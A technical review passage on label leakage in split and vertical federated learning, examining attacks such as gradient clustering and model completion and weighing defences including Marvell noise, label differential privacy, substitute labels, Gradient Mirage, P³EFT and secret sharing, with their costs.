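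They report a sharp fall in attack accuracy, but much of it comes from how they rescaled the results. They divided each new accuracy by the random-guess accuracy on the new task, then multiplied by the random-guess accuracy on the original task. With two classes instead of ten, a perfect attack would score only 20% (100% ÷ 50% × 10%). The table shows the accuracies with this rescaling undone for the two tasks described above.

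| Task and attack | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy, as reported (%) | New accuracy, actual (%) | Random guessing on the new task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even, clustering | 85.5 | 17.0 | 85.0 | 50 |
| MNIST, odd or even, completion | 93.9 | 18.7 | 93.3 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10, five classes, clustering | 18.7 | 17.3 | 34.6 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, five classes, completion | 29.6 | 23.5 | 47.0 | 20 |

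Random guessing becomes easier with fewer classes, so some correction is necessary. A fairer one is the share of the gap between random guessing and perfect accuracy that the attack closes. For model completion, that share fell from 93% to 87% on MNIST and rose from 22% to 34% on CIFAR-10. For clustering, it fell from 84% to 70% on MNIST and rose from 10% to 18% on CIFAR-10.

The MNIST result even counts against the argument. Odd digits don't look alike, so if the embeddings fall into odd and even groups with 85% accuracy, the bottom model probably learned that division from the labels.

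Clustering embeddings does seem to depend on groups in the features, while an attacker with some labelled examples depends on them less. On the most heavily merged tasks, clustering was no better than random guessing on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and only slightly better on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10. Model completion, which uses some labelled examples, still reached about one and a half times the accuracy of random guessing on all three. Liu and colleagues also found that changing the task made practically no difference to the attack that reads labels from the signs of gradients.

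### Does information about the label grow with depth?

Liu and colleagues explain their results with a theory about mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They estimated the mutual information between each layer's output and the label, and found that it rose with depth. The highest value in the top model was 13 to 307 times the highest in the bottom model. They conclude that bottom models mainly extract features and that the top model connects these features to the labels.

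They also offer a proof that the information must grow. It treats the network as a chain that runs from the features $X$ through each layer's output $T$ to the label $Y$, and assumes that $X$ says nothing more about $Y$ once $T$ is known. It follows that

$$I(T;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(T;Y\mid X)$$

The last term can't be negative, so $T$ contains at least as much information about the label as $X$ does.

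The chain is in the wrong order. A network's prediction comes at the end of it, but the true label doesn't, because users decide whether to buy outside the network. The platform computes $T$ from $X$, so the correct chain is $Y \to X \to T$. The data processing inequality, which says that processing data cannot add information, then gives

$$I(T;Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

Suppose the platform's only feature is a number from 1 to 4, and users with even numbers buy. A layer that produces one output for 1 and 2 and another for 3 and 4 destroys all the information about the label, and no later layer can restore it.

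The proof's own assumption doesn't produce growth either. If the weights are fixed, anyone who knows $X$ can calculate $T$, so $I(T;Y\mid X)$ is zero and the two sides are equal.

Information can increase with depth in two ways. First, the top model may combine embeddings from several parties, so its first layer can hold more information than any one party's bottom model. Liu and colleagues saw a jump at this layer on some datasets when they added parties. Second, for training examples, the weights depend on the labels, so $T$ can reveal something about a user's label that $X$ doesn't. This means $I(T;Y\mid X)$, which measures the true leak, can be above zero.

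With a single feature party and new examples, the measured rise must have another explanation. The joint model was 97.1% accurate on MNIST in that setting. Fano's inequality, which links accuracy to information, implies that the embedding contains at least 3.0 of the label's 3.3 bits. A far lower estimate means the estimator missed information that the top model used.

More plausibly, the label becomes easier to extract with depth, even though deeper layers contain no more information about it. Clustering and tuning on a few examples both need a label that is easy to extract, which would explain why these attacks weaken when the parties cut the network earlier. An attacker with more labelled examples might still recover the label from an early layer.

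### What a readable trained model gives away

Hiding every gradient stops the Label Enumeration Attack. It also stops the active form of model completion if the parties compute the weight updates on secret shares, because the platform can't enlarge updates it doesn't control. Passive model completion and the spectral attack still work, since they need only the finished bottom model and the platform's features. Zheng and colleagues study the case where cryptography may protect the training but the attacker has the trained bottom model.

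The advertiser then loses some of the model's commercial value, even if no individual label leaks. On Criteo, a feature party with 100 labels could build a substitute that was 67.9% accurate on new users, compared with 71.3% for the joint model.

Some individual labels can leak too, as the earlier example of the obscure film shows. Suppose the parties train a logistic regression from zero weights, and only one user in the dataset has watched the film. That user's residual alone then determines the sign of the film's weight. A positive weight means the user bought and a negative one means the user didn't, so once the platform receives the finished model, it can read this label with certainty without having seen any gradients.

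The parties could prevent this by keeping the platform's weights in secret shares after training as well. They would then have to run a secure computation for every prediction, and only the advertiser should receive the result.

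## What reduces the leak, and what does it cost?

Keeping every gradient and weight in secret shares is the most thorough remedy, but it also requires the most computation and communication. In most published defences, which require less of both, the advertiser still sends gradients that the platform can read, but first adds noise to them or computes them from altered labels. The advertiser can't remove all information about the labels, because the platform's bottom model would then learn nothing. But training needs this information only on average over many users, so a defence can try to hide each individual user's label.

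### Adding noise to the gradients

In the earlier example with a linear top model, every gradient lies on the line through (2, 1), with buyers on one side and non-buyers on the other. If the advertiser adds isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction, half of it falls at right angles to the line. The platform can ignore that half by looking only at positions along the line. With an embedding of 128 numbers, 127/128 of the noise disturbs training without hiding the labels.

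Li and colleagues designed Marvell to avoid this waste. For each batch, the advertiser does the following:

1. It computes the average gradient of the buyers, the average gradient of the non-buyers, and the difference $\Delta g$ between them. It also measures how widely each group's gradients spread around their average.
2. It sets a noise budget of $s\,\lVert\Delta g\rVert^2$, where $s$ is a number it chooses in advance.
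3. It searches for the best way to divide the budget between the two groups, and between noise along the direction of $\Delta g$ and noise in all directions.
4. It draws fresh noise for each user and adds it to that user's gradient.

Most of the useful noise lies along $\Delta g$, where it makes the two groups overlap. The group with the narrower spread may also receive some isotropic noise, because the difference in spread could otherwise reveal the labels. The noise has zero mean, so the platform's weight updates are still correct on average.

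A simplified case shows how much the shape matters. Suppose that all gradients within a group are identical and that both groups receive the same noise. For an embedding of $d$ numbers, the best possible attacker then achieves

$$\text{leak AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2s}}\right)\ \text{with noise along } \Delta g, \qquad \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{2s}}\right)\ \text{with isotropic noise}$$

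where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With $s = 4$ and $d = 128$, the values are 0.64 and almost exactly 1. Isotropic noise would need 128 times the budget to hide the labels equally well.

#### The bound on leak AUC

Marvell comes with a theorem that covers every scoring rule. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily an observer can tell two distributions apart and is zero if they are the same. Let $D$ be the divergence of the buyers' noisy gradients from the non-buyers', plus the divergence in the other direction. If $D$ is below 4, then

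$$\text{leak AUC} \;\le\; \frac12+\frac{\sqrt D}{2}-\frac{D}{8}$$

The proof first uses a standard inequality to show that, at any threshold, the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by at most $\sqrt D/2$. The right-hand side of the bound is the largest possible area under an ROC curve that satisfies this limit.

In the simplified case, $D$ equals $1/s$, so $s = 4$ guarantees a leak AUC of at most 0.72. Lowering that limit to 0.6 would take an $s$ of about 22. The theorem holds for any distributions, but Marvell calculates its noise by assuming that each group's gradients follow a normal distribution with equal spread in all directions. The advertiser therefore can't treat the calculated $D$ as exact for real gradients.

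In the 2021 experiments on skin images, the leak AUC fell from nearly 1 to about 0.5 with $s = 4$, for both gradient length and direction. Isotropic noise did much worse against the direction attack, where the leak AUC stayed above 0.9 even when the total variance of the noise was more than 20 times the squared length of the longest gradient in the batch. Each gradient has 1,600 numbers, so at 20 times the squared length, the standard deviation of the noise in any one direction is only about 0.11 times the length of the longest gradient.

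Adding noise to the gradients reduces the leak, but it also slows training and makes the model less accurate. Li and colleagues trained more than 20 models per method on each dataset, varying the amount of noise. At the same test performance, Marvell almost always leaked less than isotropic noise.

They also tried a simpler method, max_norm, which needs no tuning. It adds noise along each gradient's line until the expected squared length matches that of the longest gradient in the batch. If the longest gradient is nine times as long as a non-buyer's, the noise reverses the non-buyer's gradient about 45% of the time. Max_norm sometimes leaked less than Marvell at the same test performance, but it has no guarantee. It also adds no noise to the longest gradient in each batch, which usually belongs to a buyer when buyers are rare.

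#### What repeated views reveal

Marvell's bound applies to one gradient per user, but the platform receives a new one in every epoch. Each has fresh noise but depends on the same label, so averaging across epochs removes part of the noise. Li and colleagues left open whether an attacker could use old gradients. In the simplified case, if the attacker knows which end of the line belongs to buyers in each epoch, the leak AUC after $n$ epochs is $\Phi(\sqrt{n/2s})$.

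| Epochs observed, with $s = 4$ | Leak AUC of the best attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.97 |

The advertiser would need 30 times the noise budget to keep the leak AUC at 0.64 over 30 epochs. A real attacker would do somewhat worse than the results in the table, because it would have to estimate the direction of the line in each epoch.

In later tests, however, the attack that groups gradients by similarity stayed accurate against Marvell, label differential privacy and gradient compression. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees little when the budget is small. The spectral attack avoids the noise altogether because it uses embeddings instead of gradients.

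Gradient compression, which sets the smallest entries of a gradient to zero, gave no protection in these tests, even when it removed 90% of the entries. The attack relies on the gradient's direction, which depends mostly on the largest entries.

### Does differential privacy fit this problem?

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect what an observer sees. A randomised method satisfies it if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set of outcomes $S$,

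$$\Pr(\text{outcome in } S \text{ with one dataset}) \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr(\text{outcome in } S \text{ with the other}) + \delta$$

Developers normally use differential privacy to hide whether a person's record was in the training data, by adding noise to a sum or average over many people. Smaller values of its parameters $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy.

Li and colleagues argue that this doesn't suit split learning because the platform already knows who is in each batch, so there is no participation to hide. Each returned gradient also belongs to one user, and the advertiser can't average or shuffle the gradients before sending them.

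Tests of DP-SGD, the usual way to train neural networks with differential privacy, support this argument. The clustering attack usually recovered more labels correctly than the joint model predicted. The attack became inaccurate only on three of the four image datasets when $\epsilon$ was below 1, and in those cases the joint model became inaccurate too. A likely reason is that DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients of the top model's weights, and the platform never receives those gradients.

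#### Noise before encryption

Hu and colleagues nevertheless recommend differential privacy for encrypted logistic regression. In their protocol, each party adds normally distributed noise to its part of every user's residual before encrypting it. A platform that solves the equations for the residuals then gets noisy values, whose signs no longer reliably match the labels. The noise harms the model less because the gradient averages it over the batch. Noise with a standard deviation of 16 per user has a standard deviation of only 1 when averaged over 256 users.

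They tested this in 2022 on two tasks, telling handwritten zeros from ones and predicting credit card defaults, with batches of 256. Without noise, the sign rule identified every label correctly during the first several epochs on the digits. At all three noise levels they tried, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Test accuracy on the digits stayed above 90% with $\epsilon$ as low as 0.2, though zeros and ones are among the easiest digits to tell apart. The noise level in their formula grows roughly with the square root of the number of epochs, which accounts for an attacker who averages over repeated views.

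Hu and colleagues accept the same objection as Li and colleagues. They explicitly don't claim differential privacy as a formal guarantee, because both parties know whose records are in the training set. They use the noise only to obscure values, which can stop an attack even though the definition of differential privacy doesn't describe this problem.

They instead prove a weaker result. With zero starting weights and a learning rate of 0.01, the sign rule is guaranteed to work for about the first 277 steps without noise, or about the first 115 if noise changes the gradient by up to 1 in length. The attack may still work after that, so shortening the guaranteed period doesn't ensure that the advertiser is safe once it ends.

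#### Protecting the label instead of the record

Label differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one person's label. It does suit messages about individuals. In its simplest form, called randomised response, the advertiser flips each label once before training, with probability

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{\epsilon}}$$

and uses the altered label from then on. Every gradient comes from the altered label, so even an attacker who reads gradients perfectly learns only that label. Repeated views don't help, because the advertiser doesn't flip the label again. Li and colleagues treat label differential privacy as inapplicable too, but this argument holds for a gradient that concerns one person.

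The tradeoff is difficult when buyers are rare. The table shows a hypothetical case in which 100 of 10,000 users bought and the attacker knows nothing else about them.

| $\epsilon$ | Labels flipped | Leak AUC | Share of users labelled "buyer" who really bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.73 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.95 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.99 | 60% |

The last column applies to both the advertiser's training data and the attacker's list. With $\epsilon = 1$, individual buyers are well hidden, but 97% of the people labeled as buyers in the training data bought nothing. The advertiser can correct for the known flipping rate, but it needs far more data to reach the same accuracy. With $\epsilon = 5$, both the training data and the attacker's list contain far fewer errors.

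If the clustering attack is still accurate under label differential privacy, either the advertiser has flipped few labels or the features already predict most labels. No protection of the labels can stop an attacker from predicting them from the features.

### Training on substitute labels

A label party can also train on substitute labels and translate the model's predictions back. Liu and colleagues proposed a confusional autoencoder for this in 2021. It consists of two small networks. The encoder turns each true label $y$ into a list of probabilities $\tilde y$, and the decoder turns that list back into a label $\hat y$. Before the joint training starts, the label party trains both on random labels to reduce

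$$\mathrm{CE}(y,\hat y)\;-\;\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(y,\tilde y)\;-\;\lambda_2\,\mathrm{Entropy}(\tilde y)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy. The first term makes the decoder accurate, the second pushes the substitute away from the true label, and the third spreads its probability over several classes. The parties then train on the substitutes without any other change to the protocol, and only the label party has the decoder.

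The table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent. The first number is the share of labels the attacker recovered, and the number in brackets is the joint model's accuracy. Discrete SGD is an older defence that rounds gradient values to a few levels.

| Defence | Reading each user's gradient | Gradient inversion, batches of 2,048 | Model completion, 40 known labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 (83.1) | 89.3 (81.5) | 69.8 (81.1) |
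| Noise on gradients | 49.1 (83.2) | 14.4 (46.9) | 30.6 (51.7) |
| Discrete SGD | 94.0 (74.7) | 89.0 (71.1) | 25.2 (67.1) |
| Autoencoder, $\lambda_2 = 1$ | 0.0 (80.5) | 24.7 (80.3) | 64.2 (79.7) |
| Autoencoder with discrete SGD, $\lambda_2 = 1$ | 0.0 (79.5) | 6.0 (72.5) | 28.0 (73.7) |

The autoencoder lowered the joint model's accuracy by only one to three percentage points, but it hardly affected model completion. Liu and colleagues explain that the attacker can use its known labels to learn how the substitute labels relate to the real classes. Adding discrete SGD weakened the attack but lowered the joint model's accuracy by about seven points compared with no defence. With $\lambda_2 = 0.5$, the combination was better balanced, as the attacker recovered 31.7% of labels and the joint model was 79.3% accurate.

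The zeros in the table overstate the protection. Guessing would recover 10% of the labels, so an attack that never finds the right label must be detecting the substitution. The encoder gives every example of a class the same substitute label. Early in training, when the model's predictions are about equal across classes, the residual $p-\tilde y$ is nearly the same for all examples of one class and different for other classes. An attacker who groups the gradients and knows one example per class should be able to undo the defence. Liu and colleagues did not test this, but the model completion results are consistent with it.

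#### Splitting each class into several

*Training on Fake Labels* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents SecDT, which gives examples of the same class different substitute labels. Suppose the advertiser replaces its two classes with six. It randomly assigns three to buyers and three to non-buyers, then gives each user a random class from their group's three. To make a prediction, it compares the total probability of the three buyer classes with that of the three non-buyer classes.

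SecDT also makes all gradients in a batch equally long, normally by scaling them to the average length. For the four users in the earlier table, the average length is about 1.12, so non-buyer B's gradient would become five times as long and buyer A's would shrink to 56% of its length. This defeats an attack that infers labels from gradient length, but it distorts training, because users the model already predicts well now affect the bottom model as much as those it gets wrong. The advertiser also adds random noise to the substitute labels to hide how many classes there are.

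On the Avazu advertising data, SecDT reduced the attack AUC by about 0.45. The tests covered attacks based on gradient length and gradient direction, the spectral attack, and model completion. A drop that large would leave an attack at chance level only if its AUC started at about 0.95, so the figure probably applies more to the gradient attacks than to the spectral attack, which was already much weaker on Avazu without SecDT. Jiang and colleagues report that SecDT leaked less than Marvell without reducing the model's test performance much. They also criticise Marvell for needing extra computation.

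The SecDT paper does not test an attacker who clusters gradients. If buyers and non-buyers are each divided into three classes, such an attacker might find six groups. If 1% of users buy, each buyer group contains about 0.3% of users and each non-buyer group about 33%, so the attacker could identify the buyers by group size. The advertiser could prevent this by dividing non-buyers into many more classes than buyers, but SecDT divides the classes equally by default, so its safety against clustering depends on the label noise.

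### Protecting labels on a rented server

When a client fine-tunes a language model on someone else's server, the server must receive a gradient for every token. Without a defence, gradient matching recovers nearly all the text that counts towards the loss. Gradient Mirage (Miao et al., 2026) changes the gradient in three ways.

1. The client trains its own last layers on every token, but computes the gradient for the server from only some of the tokens.
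2. It multiplies the gradient by a random number.
3. It randomly changes the gradient's direction while keeping its length.

The server looks for a complete text that would produce the gradient it received. Because the gradient comes from a different loss, no plausible text would produce it.

Unlike the decoy rows described earlier, tokens left out of the loss mostly don't reveal which ones count. The client's last layers let later tokens draw on earlier ones, so a left-out token still affects the predictions of later tokens that are in the loss, and its gradient usually isn't zero. The random multiplier adds little work for the client because backpropagation is linear. If the client sends the server three times the true gradient, it gets back three times the gradient for its first layers and can divide by three.

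Hiding the length of the gradient already weakens the attack, which did much worse in the earlier tests when it compared only directions. The client changes the direction by drawing from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell curve on a sphere. If $\mu$ is the true direction, the probability density of sending $x$ is proportional to

$$e^{\kappa\,\mu\cdot x}$$

and larger values of $\kappa$ keep $x$ closer to $\mu$. This gives a form of differential privacy. For two true directions a distance $r$ apart, the chances of sending any given $x$ differ by at most a factor of $e^{\kappa r}$.

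That guarantee is weak if the direction has to stay accurate. A gradient row in a model such as Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers. Keeping an average cosine of 0.6 with the true direction takes a $\kappa$ of about 4,000, and the probability of the same output may then differ by a factor of $e^{40}$ between two true directions only 0.01 apart. A much smaller $\kappa$ gives a stronger guarantee, but training then has to average over many tokens to find the signal. At useful accuracy, the evidence for privacy therefore comes mainly from the experiments and the masked loss. Miao and colleagues report that Gradient Mirage protected the text substantially better than defences they adapted from horizontal federated learning, with similar fine-tuning performance. They also compared it with a strict form of differential privacy for whole sequences.

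#### Splitting the gradient between requests

P³EFT, by Zmushko and colleagues, is for clients who share their inputs with the server but want to keep the labels private. The server holds the large model, and the client trains a small final layer and adapters, which are small additions to the model. P³EFT uses the linearity of backpropagation to avoid sending the true gradient.

With two servers, the client draws a large random vector $z$ and sends $g+z$ to one server and $g-z$ to the other. Averaging the two results gives the exact weight gradient, and neither server sees $g$. The protection fails if the servers compare their messages. With a single server, the client sends several random-looking gradients and combines the results using secret multipliers. For example, to hide the gradient (0.2, 0.1), it can send (3, −5) and (5.8, −10.1). Twice the first result minus the second gives the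 result for the true gradient.

Unlike adding noise to the gradients, this method changes the training result only through rounding. It adds computation and traffic, since each extra gradient requires another backward pass through the large model. The client must also hide its weight updates, because a server that has the adapter weights from before and after a step may be able to calculate the gradient. Zmushko and colleagues suggest that no server should handle two steps in a row.

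The version for one server seems less secure. The server returns a sum over the batch, so the client must use the same multipliers for every example in a request. With two classes and a linear final layer, the true gradients of the whole batch lie on one line. A server that has received two sets of random-looking gradients could search for the combination that puts all the examples on a line. With many examples, only the client's combination should work, and the directions of the gradients along that line would reveal the two groups. The client could reduce this risk by using more servers or making its final layers deeper.

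The activations also leak labels, because training gradually separates those of the two classes. Zmushko and colleagues therefore protect the activations with a different method, which relies on adapters being small enough for the parties to keep several sets and switch between them. They tested P³EFT on DeBERTa-v2-XXLarge, Flan-T5 Large and LLaMA-2 7B and report that it loses much less accuracy than earlier split learning defences.

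### Making the bottom model less informative

Liu, Xu and colleagues, whose 2026 study compared attacks on different tasks, propose moving the cut towards the input instead of adding noise. The label party then holds more layers, which should make the bottom model less useful for model completion and for clustering embeddings.

Splitting the network at an earlier layer also weakened the clustering attack and ExPLoit on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Clustering remained accurate with only two classes, so the advertiser would gain little from an earlier split.

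This defence makes it easier for the label party to reconstruct the feature party's features, because embeddings from early layers usually stay closer to the original data. The messages may also get larger. In Li and colleagues' skin image network, an embedding has 1,600 numbers if the network is cut after the fourth layer, compared with 64 if it is cut after the last hidden layer. The label party also has to do more of the computation.

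Zheng and colleagues change the training objective without moving the cut. Their potential energy loss makes embeddings of the same class repel each other, like particles with the same charge, which pushes them towards the boundary between classes. This makes it harder for an attacker to find that boundary from a few labelled examples, or to cluster the embeddings by class. The advertiser would still need another defence for the gradients.

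### Keeping the gradients hidden throughout

Cryptography can remove the gradient leak without adding noise if no party reassembles a gradient from its pieces. In the earlier example with a random mask, the leak happened when the advertiser sent the decrypted total, 56.5, back to the platform, which held the mask, 57.3.

Suppose the parties keep these numbers as shares and also share the platform's weight, which is 0.40. The platform holds 12.40 and the advertiser holds −12.00. With a learning rate of 0.1, each party updates its own share:

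| | Share of the weight | Share of the gradient | New share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 12.40 | −57.3 | 18.13 |
| Advertiser | −12.00 | 56.5 | −17.65 |
| Total | 0.40 | −0.8 | 0.48 |

The weight has correctly moved from 0.40 to 0.48, but neither party knows either value. At the next step, the platform multiplies its share by each user's feature. The advertiser encrypts its share and sends it to the platform, which multiplies it by the feature and adds a new mask before returning the result. Real protocols do this with tables of numbers and draw the shares from a fixed range of integers, so that a single share reveals nothing.

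During training, this stops attacks that use the sign, length or direction of gradients, gradient matching, or equations based on batch averages. Packing extra numbers into an encrypted message doesn't help the platform either, because it never receives the decrypted total. For this reason, Hu and colleagues mention secret sharing as an alternative to their own noise.

#### Traffic and delay

In the Criteo network described earlier, Paillier encryption with a 2,048-bit key would make each table of numbers 64 times larger. With batches of 1,024 users and 128 numbers per embedding, one table contains 131,072 numbers, which take up about 1 megabyte at 64 bits each. Encrypted, each number takes up 4,096 bits and the table about 67 megabytes. Sending one such table per step for 20,000 steps would take about 1.3 terabytes instead of 21 gigabytes. Encrypted arithmetic also adds a great deal of computation.

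Secret sharing uses ordinary-sized numbers but requires more messages. To multiply a table of 1,024 users and 500 features by a 500 × 128 table of weights using Beaver triples, each party reveals masked versions of both tables, which together contain 576,000 numbers. With one such multiplication per step, each party sends about 4.6 megabytes per step, or 92 gigabytes over 20,000 steps.

Network delay also slows training. If a training step needs ten exchanges and each takes 20 milliseconds, the parties wait 0.2 seconds per step, which adds up to over an hour in a run of more than 18,000 steps. Deep networks need many more exchanges, because functions such as ReLU require the parties to compare numbers without seeing them. Many protocols therefore use simpler models or replace these functions with polynomials, which can reduce accuracy.

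#### What predictions still reveal

Using the trained model can leak data, because its predictions contain information about the training data. Hu and colleagues warn that predictions could reveal part of the data when there are few features. If only the advertiser receives predictions, the labels are safe from the platform, but the advertiser may learn something about viewing records. When two users look the same in the advertiser's data but get different predictions, the difference must come from the platform's features.

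The platform may need the model's predictions to decide who sees an ad. The predictions are meant to show who is likely to buy, but they may also reveal individual labels. Take the logistic regression in which only one user had watched an obscure film. If the platform can request predictions for made-up users, it can compare that user's prediction with the prediction for an otherwise identical user who hasn't seen the film. If the real user's prediction is higher, that user bought.

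Secret sharing can't prevent predictions from leaking labels, because the predictions are its intended output. Differential privacy is better suited to this leak than to the one through individual gradients. The parties can add noise to each batch-averaged gradient while it is still split into shares, which limits how much any one label affects the finished model and therefore its predictions. Hu and colleagues expect combining cryptography with differential privacy to work best in practice. The advertiser would then need more computation and traffic for the cryptography, and the noise would make the model less accurate.
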